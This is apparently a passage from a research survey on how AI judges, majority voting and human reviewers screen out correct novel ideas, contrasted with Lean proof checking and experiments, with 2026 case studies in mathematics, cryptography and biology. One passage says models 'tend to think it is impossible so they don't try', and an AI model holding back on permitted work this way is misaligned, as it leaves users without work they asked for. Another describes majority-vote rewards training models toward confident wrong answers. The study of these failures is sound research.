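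Searching can also make a judge too strict. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieved papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, the judge, like the reviewers, first called a combination of two concepts novel. It reversed its verdict after reading separate papers on each concept, although neither paper had combined them. This error is especially likely for discoveries that connect two known subjects.

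### Serious flaws in research proposals

A new idea may come with an experiment that can't test it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this before anyone spends money on the work. It uses 1,099 proposals extracted from ICLR papers, with the results removed. Reviewers had rated the methods of 641 papers as sound and those of 458 as weak. Soundness here is a judgment about promise, since a sound experiment may well show that its hypothesis is false.

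Twelve models judged the proposals, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one, with instructions to answer "low soundness" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The last column shows the share of sound proposals approved divided by the share of weak proposals approved.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
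| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |

With the standard prompt, a developer learns almost nothing from a judge's approval. With the strict prompt, approval is somewhat more informative on average, but the judges reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4, one of the better judges with the standard prompt, rejects every proposal with the strict one.

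The reviewers had read complete papers, so their ratings may partly reflect results that the models couldn't see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

Models notice flaws that are severe enough. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. However, it misses many of the weaknesses that reviewers find in real proposals.

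### How human reviewers treat novel work

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging AI. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS machine learning conference suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions might change with different reviewers. They also compared human reviews with those of an AI system called Reviewer2, using critical flaws that any reviewer had found and a model had confirmed against the paper. Human reviews mentioned 31% of these flaws, while Reviewer2 mentioned 64%.

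People may also mark novel work down. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 evaluators, who produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

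The second finding is more convincing than the first because random assignment ensures that experts and outsiders judge proposals of similar quality. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so the novel proposals may have been weaker than the conventional ones in other ways. The experiment also doesn't show which proposals would have worked, because the scores only rate their promise.

In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 and indexed in Web of Science, a citation database. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run. Over the first few years, however, novel articles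 were less likely to be among the most cited, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Funders who judge by early citations would therefore undervalue novel articles.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and Evans, who found that reviewers' ratings rose very slightly with perplexity. But Zhang and Evans studied papers that a conference had already accepted, whereas grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet. The three studies also define novelty differently, by keywords, by cited journals and by the wording of an abstract.

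### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI hypotheses

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses close to their own work. A model extracted the puzzle addressed in each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses to solve these puzzles without seeing the authors' own. Each author received five of the proposed hypotheses and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings that passed the quality checks.

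Because the scientists rated novelty and probability separately, Bao and colleagues could estimate how much each contributed to a scientist's willingness to pursue an idea. Probability mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The positive coefficient for novelty means that scientists tended to prefer the more novel of two hypotheses that seemed equally probable and feasible.

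The more a hypothesis resembled the author's own, the more willing the author was to pursue it, because it seemed more probable, though less novel. The scientists may have been filtering hypotheses by familiarity, but resemblance may also have been real evidence. They had already written up their studies, so most of them knew whether their own hypothesis had held up. If it had, a similar one was more likely to be true.

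Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Their reluctance therefore did not come from doubts about whether the ideas were new or true.

AI judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. Two of the models also rated hypotheses from the papers themselves, and both rated the AI hypotheses as more novel on average. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 and the papers' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support that difference. Automatic measures of novelty, including perplexity and distance in meaning, were close to chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist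 would call more novel.

Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their preferences up to 27% better than leading AI judges did. But using such a model as a reward could train an AI system to favor whatever scientists already find probable, including ideas that resemble their own.

The survey also found that models seldom propose that an expected effect does not exist. Scientists did so in 0.8% of the papers, and all 26 models did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. One possible reason is that journals prefer to publish positive results, so the models' training text contains few examples. When an expected effect is absent, models may never propose the correct hypothesis for a judge to evaluate.

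### Which way the bias runs

With the prompts in RQ-Bench and the survey, AI judges overrated the novelty of model-written ideas compared with experts. Human evaluators leaned against novelty when they had to commit money or their own time. If a research system used an AI judge to select novel ideas and then asked scientists which ones to fund, the AI judge could let through routine ideas in new wording, and the scientists could reject correct but improbable ones.

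All of this evidence concerns whether ideas are new or promising, so the number of correct ideas that would fail screening is unknown. The survey came closest to assessing truth by asking for a probability, but nobody tested the hypotheses afterward. To count false rejections, researchers would have to run experiments on a random sample of the ideas a judge had rejected.

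## Mathematics: choosing answers by majority and by proof

Rejected answers in mathematics are much easier to test than rejected research ideas that need months of laboratory work, because many problems have a known answer and a program can check a formal proof. Researchers can therefore apply a familiarity-based filter and an independent check to the same outputs and see which correct answers the filter discards.

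The usual filter is majority voting, also called self-consistency. It keeps the answer a model gives most often to a problem and ignores the reasoning behind each answer.

### Eight right answers and forty wrong ones

Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times. The correct answer, 12, appears in 8 samples, and a wrong answer, 18, appears in 40. The other 52 samples are scattered over many other wrong answers. A vote that picks the most common answer returns 18.

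Drawing more samples makes majority voting less accurate when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in this case, the chance of the vote picking the right answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows. If the model gives the right answer 8% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 100 samples would choose the right answer less than once in 400,000 attempts, even though the chance that at least one of those samples is right is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%.

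If the two probabilities were reversed, the vote would be right almost every time, even though a single sample would be right only 40% of the time. This is why developers use voting. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Samples from one model are not independent in this sense, because they share the model's errors.

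### Found but not chosen

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model generates a correct answer that is then not selected. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct try 128 competition problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries per problem, and on 98.44% with 10,000. They tested three ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, a reward model that scores each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

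The model found the right answer to 126 of the 128 problems. That method chose it for 53 of them and did not choose it for the other 73.

Some of them may have been lucky guesses, since 10,000 tries give a model many chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers from an easier set of school problems, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. Among 15 solutions to problems that the model rarely solved, 11 had sound reasoning, one did not, and three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Grading against that answer would mark every correct solution to the problem as an error. It was also the only problem in the set for which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the official answer in 10,000 tries.

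The gap is smaller for newer models, but it remains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 answers sampled for each problem. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have helped, because none of them was right.

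### Recovering a correct minority answer

Overriding the majority vote will correct some errors and introduce others. Ma and Zhang counted the two separately. In one method, the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and if enough of them agreed on a different answer, it replaced the one chosen by vote. Requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67 per 100 cases. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and introduced none.

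That gain is well short of the 9.3 points that choosing perfectly among the samples would have added. It is still larger than the gain from asking the same model to reason about the problem eight more times, which rarely changed the vote. Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on how plausible the number seems, although the model can still write a program that solves the wrong problem.

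Adding a second, more accurate model corrected as many as 9.04 errors per 100 cases. But the combination never clearly beat the more accurate model alone, so a developer with access to that model may as well start with it.

Other methods examine the reasoning. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses rewards to train a model to combine several solutions into one answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes AgentAuditor, which compares the reasoning of several AI agents instead of counting their answers. The table covers GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and AMC, a set of harder competition problems.

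| Starting point | Right after auditing, GSM8K | Right after auditing, AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong, a minority right | 65.35% | 81.82% |
| Majority right | 97.28% | 91.67% |

A majority vote scores 0% on the first row and 100% on the second by definition, so whether auditing improves accuracy depends on how common each situation is. On AMC, AgentAuditor gets wrong 8.33% of the cases that the majority got right, so it improves accuracy only if there is at least one recoverable minority answer for every ten correct majorities. Ma and Zhang's tests had about one for every eight. With the same success rates there, AgentAuditor would have corrected the majority's answer in 7.6 cases out of 100 and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6.5.

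### When the vote becomes a reward

So far the vote has acted as a gate, but developers also use it as a training signal. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model practices on problems without known answers. *TTVS* (2026) gives the reward for a sample with final answer a:

reward = 1 if a is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the 40 samples with the wrong answer each get a reward of 1, and the eight with the right answer get 0. The average reward is 0.40, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The wrong answer then wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

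If each round of training doubled the odds of the majority answer against all others combined, a correct minority answer could soon disappear.

| Rounds of training | Probability of the wrong majority answer | Probability of the right answer | Chance that 16 samples include the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8% | 74% |
| 1 | 57% | 5.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 84% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.6% | 9% |
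| 10 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

After ten rounds, even a perfect checker would rarely have a correct answer to accept. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can slow this drift, but it doesn't increase the reward for the right answer.

Real training has produced the same pattern. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trains on AIME25, a set of competition problems for which its majority answers were nearly always wrong. The share of samples agreeing with the majority rose toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A developer monitoring only agreement would have seen a model becoming more certain. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this failure.

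That experiment used a small model and problems that were much too hard for it. When the majority is usually right, the same reward can teach a model to give its correct answers more consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving more weight to solutions that pass a check by an outside tool, so that a minority answer that passes can win the vote and earn the reward.

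### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes another way to find a correct minority answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that others will get it wrong.

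To see how the rule works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't, and everyone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a person inclined to say yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predicts that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). A person inclined to say no puts the probability at only 20% and predicts 66%.

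Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% say yes and 40% say no. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or 73.2%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73.2% |
| No | 40% | 26.8% |

"No" is more popular than people predicted, so the rule chooses it, while a majority vote would choose "yes". The rule works because every prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, while the actual share is one or the other. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say "yes", more than the average prediction of 76.8%, so the rule would correctly choose "yes".

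For this to work, people have to answer honestly and have a similar, roughly accurate idea of how answers would split in each case. Each answer must also attract more votes when it is true than when it is false, and the group must be large enough for the shares to be reliable. If the people who said no wrongly thought that most others agreed with them, and predicted that only 30% would say yes, the average predicted share for "yes" would fall to 58.8%. The rule would then wrongly choose "yes" as the surprisingly popular answer. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnosis and art prices, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

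Repeated samples from one language model fit these conditions less well than a crowd does, because people know different things and the samples all come from the same model. A sample that avoids a trap in a problem might still predict that most others will fall into it. Suppose the 100 samples in the earlier example predicted, on average, a 50% share for the wrong answer and 3% for the right one. The right answer's actual share of 8% would be 2.7 times its predicted share, and the wrong answer's would be 0.8 times. But a stray answer that appeared once, with a predicted share of 0.1%, would have a ratio of ten, higher than both. When many answers are possible, a developer can't simply choose the one with the highest ratio, because that favors rare mistakes.

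### How Lean accepts a proof

A proof checker tests whether an argument is valid, regardless of how popular its conclusion is. Lean, the most widely used one in recent AI work, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

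Take a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

1. Let a and b be odd. By the definition of "odd", there are whole numbers m and n such that a = 2m + 1 and b = 2n + 1.
2. Then a + b = (2m + 1) + (2n + 1).
3. By the laws of arithmetic, this equals 2(m + n + 1).
4. Because m + n + 1 is a whole number, a + b meets the definition of "even".

If the third step instead had 2(m + n), the two sides would differ by 2 and Lean would reject the proof, even if every textbook contained the same mistake. Lean would also accept a correct step that no mathematician had thought of. It does rely on accepted mathematics, including a large library called Mathlib, but a new theorem only has to follow from that mathematics, not resemble it.

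If the model in the earlier example had written a formal proof with each of its 100 answers, Lean could have accepted the eight correct ones and rejected the 40 that agreed on a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues note that with such a checker, a problem counts as solved if the model solves it at least once. Other automatic checks are less reliable. In one set of programming problems they used, 35 of 122 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the problem's own tests, sometimes because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

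Passing a proof checker greatly raises the odds that a claim is true, because almost no false theorem passes. If a checker certifies 42% of a model's true results and lets through one false result in 10,000, perhaps because of a badly written statement, the likelihood ratio is 4,200. A claim that started with odds of 1 to 99 would have odds of about 42 to 1 after passing.

We learn much less from a rejection. The theorem might be false, but the proof might also have a small gap, or nobody might have formalized a correct argument yet. A developer who treated every uncertified result as false would therefore reject many true results.

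OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026, gives an idea of how many correct results a rule requiring a complete Lean certificate could hold back. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results, or about 156, came with such a certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even if all three withdrawn proofs were among the roughly 216 results without complete certificates, the rule would have held back about 213 others. We don't know how many of those are correct, because four days is too short to find every error.

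### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. Someone could prove in Lean that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true because there are no such primes, but proving it shows nothing about primes or squares. Such a mistake is much harder to spot when a theorem depends on dozens of new definitions.

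Some formal statements leave little room for error. One of the October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A mathematician can check that statement without reading the 199-page paper.

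Other results take more work to check. A committee of five physicists is overseeing the release of OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 3 that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They planned to publish the proof only after finishing.

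A Lean certificate also doesn't establish that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this fact, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

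Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. Another estimate has a different form and a different proof in Lean. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they say that anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

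### Navier–Stokes: an expected result with a new proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and they took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

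The conclusion was not very surprising. Just before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that blowup was widely expected. He was discussing Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's proofs of forced blowup for related equations. They used AI heavily and built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) summarized their approach as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, whose slower parts amplify each correction until it takes over.

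A filter based on experts' beliefs might therefore have accepted the claim that blowup occurs, but it would not have helped check the proof, because a false proof of blowup reaches the same expected conclusion as a correct one. Majority voting has a similar limit. Long proofs seldom match word for word, so a developer could count votes only on the conclusion, and the proofs behind the most common conclusion might each contain a different error.

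Lean checked the OpenAI proof before the announcement, and Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Few people could have read the proof so quickly. Understanding the proof took longer, as the comparison by Bastounis and colleagues a month later shows.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that blowup can occur in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved unforced blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) noted the same day that both proofs had Lean versions. He ranked the new results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Euler proof first because it had a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes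 proof followed one of the expected strategies, but its paper still needed rewriting. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, made with an internal AI model, came last. It existed only as an enormous file of Lean code, and mathematicians had just begun to work out its strategy. Most of them had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but they had no written argument to judge as familiar or unfamiliar. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) notes that many AI proofs are now too big for people to digest.

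### Unique Games: an unfamiliar construction

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a coloring puzzle. Points are joined by links, and each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If a coloring satisfies every link, it is easy to find by picking a color for one point, following the links, and trying another color if that fails. The conjecture says that with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all links can be satisfied from puzzles in which almost none can. Computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems.

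OpenAI's October release included a proof of a conjecture about the difficulty of many optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof settles the question, because even slightly beating a standard approximation method is now known to be NP-hard. Unlike the Navier–Stokes result, this conjecture had divided experts. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years and never doubted the conjecture, but many of her colleagues did.

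The proof itself was even less familiar. Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes specialists had used before. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explanation. Referees normally treat such features as signs of a bad paper, and a judge grading the text by its resemblance to good mathematics would have had several reasons to reject it.

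Lean accepted the proof anyway. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" it was a proof, although apparently nobody understood it yet. Specialists believed the result within about a day because they trusted the certificate, and only then started working out why it was true.

In the same release, OpenAI answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its bits if it could consult a suitable ordinary function. OpenAI's answer was yes, but most researchers in the area had expected no. A filter based on those researchers' beliefs would have favored the wrong answer.

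### HAWK: an attack that reviewers had missed

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to be safe against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving 128 bits would cut the work of an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

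A weakness in a candidate was unsurprising. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that researchers had broken several earlier candidates, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. Nobody had seen this particular attack before, though. Claude took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to develop and verify it, while people mainly managed the project and verified computations.

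Models may also hold back from such work. Willison (2026) quotes prompts that Anthropic's researchers shared, apparently from a companion project on a weakened version of the AES cipher. One includes the claim that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". If that diagnosis is right, a model's expectations can suppress a discovery before any gate or vote is applied, and in this case a user overcame them by persisting.

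HAWK's designers had a strong interest in its survival, yet they accepted the attack almost at once, without needing a Lean certificate. An attack comes with a procedure and a calculation of how much computation it requires, which other cryptographers can examine and partly test by computer. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an article from Leiden University, some of the designers' own university, also described the finding as a real weakness.

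### Discoveries that nobody filtered

These successes show a way around the filter, but they don't measure how many true claims filters reject. OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results before publishing them, but nobody first tested whether a familiarity-based filter would have accepted them. Any correct proofs that a vote or a skeptical judge discarded would be missing from the published results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results, and the unsuccessful attempts may include correct arguments that nobody recognized.

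Researchers could use the certified results to test AI judges. They could give the judges the statement and written proof of each result, without the Lean certificate, along with versions containing a deliberate error. The verdicts would show how often the judges reject correct proofs and whether they can tell them from altered ones. The judges would need training cutoffs before October 2026, since a newer model might remember which theorems are true.

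## Scientific findings that need an experiment

Lean can certify a theorem without any measurement, but establishing what an enzyme does inside a virus requires an experiment, and experiments cost money and take time. Familiarity can influence which scientific claims people or AI systems choose to test and how they interpret the results.

### An enzyme with repeated DNA beside it

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its main part is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a second gene, whose role is unknown, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists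 turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, such a row stores the short guides that determine which stretch of DNA CRISPR's enzyme cuts.

The search began with a single prompt telling Claude to look for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases in a very large DNA database. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents then worked for 21 hours. They gathered some 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. One agent was looking at the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noticed the repeats, which it called "spectacular". The agent compared the system with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before submitting it as new, according to 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

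Most software for this kind of search contains a familiarity-based filter. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that it retrieves relatives of known systems and sorts them by features that people chose in advance, so it misses anything odd that those features don't cover. A biologist could notice the oddity by reading the DNA, but can't read billions of sequences. The AI agents could read more of them, and they counted strangeness in a candidate's favor.

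Familiarity may still have helped this candidate, because its repeats look like the most famous repeats in biology. Yoon and colleagues also traced the discovery to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agents may be worse at noticing oddities that trigger no such signal. To find out what the agents overlooked, people would have to examine a sample of the roughly 3,480 candidates they dropped.

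### True, new, and found by the AI

The finding could be true without being new, and it could be both without being the AI's own work. Each question needs different evidence.

Anyone with the data can check that the repeats are in the DNA sequence, but nobody knows what they do. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats appears as separate short RNA molecules when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, so the phage probably uses the repeats for something. Nobody has shown that the system edits genes, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it might lead to a new way of doing so. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary, and when Anthropic updated its announcement in late October, it still described the function as unknown. Finding the function of such repeats can take decades. Researchers described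 CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but experiments revealed their role in bacterial defense only in 2007.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding is new. He told CNN that it is "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He says he described the system in 2022, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026). If he did, a literature search could not have found his unpublished work, so a search that finds nothing shows at most that a finding is new to the published record.

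Mestre had also used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that his team had shared its research with the model. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he can't demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more closely, and gave it more prior knowledge, than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

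It is unclear how much help Claude had. Anthropic says that people wrote the initial prompt and did the laboratory work, while the agents decided which candidates looked interesting. The agents' session records support the claim that an agent spotted the repeats, but they don't establish how much expert judgment went into choosing this family of enzymes or setting up the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at "grunt work" under expert direction. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit for taking a broad instruction and judging for themselves what mattered in the data.

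For a familiarity-based filter, the most important question is whether the finding is true, and the priority dispute affects the evidence for that. If Mestre's group and the agents found the same pattern independently, their agreement makes the finding less new but more likely to be right. If the search was somehow informed by Mestre's work, the second discovery adds much less support. The laboratory result supports the finding equally in both cases.

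### New materials that were not new

An experiment can also let a false claim through. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. In 17 days, the lab apparently made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

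A-Lab checked its products with X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software could compare each measured pattern with the one expected for the predicted compound. A good match counted as evidence that the robots had made that compound.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. One problem was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas different elements often share positions in real materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Leeman, Liu and colleagues also judged the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable.

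The robots had done real experiments, but the software then accepted a claim because the data resembled the predicted pattern. If a known compound produces nearly the same pattern as the predicted one, a match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish them. An experiment independently checks a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. The RNA measurement on the phage does this for the claim that the repeats are active, since inert repeats would probably not have produced separate RNA molecules. It doesn't check whether the system edits genes, because the same RNA could appear either way.

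### Predicting results in advance

If an AI system could accurately predict the results of experiments, scientists would need to run fewer of them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can do this. Experts turned papers published after March 31, 2025, into 405 tasks from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each task described an experiment, and the model had to predict its outcome by choosing an option, giving a number or writing an answer. Building the set took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

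The 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, got between 14% and 26% of the outcomes right. A separate group of human experts got about 20%. These scores are far below those on BrainBench, where models only had to recognize which of two versions of an abstract was real.

Although the best models were slightly more accurate than the experts, the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both the experts and the models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

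If a laboratory skips every experiment whose outcome seems highly predictable and records the forecast instead, about one in five of the recorded results will be wrong when it relies on the experts' ratings, compared with about four in five when it relies on the models' ratings. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference.

Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Facts that the models supplied themselves did not help and often lowered accuracy, because they included irrelevant details or misleading assumptions.

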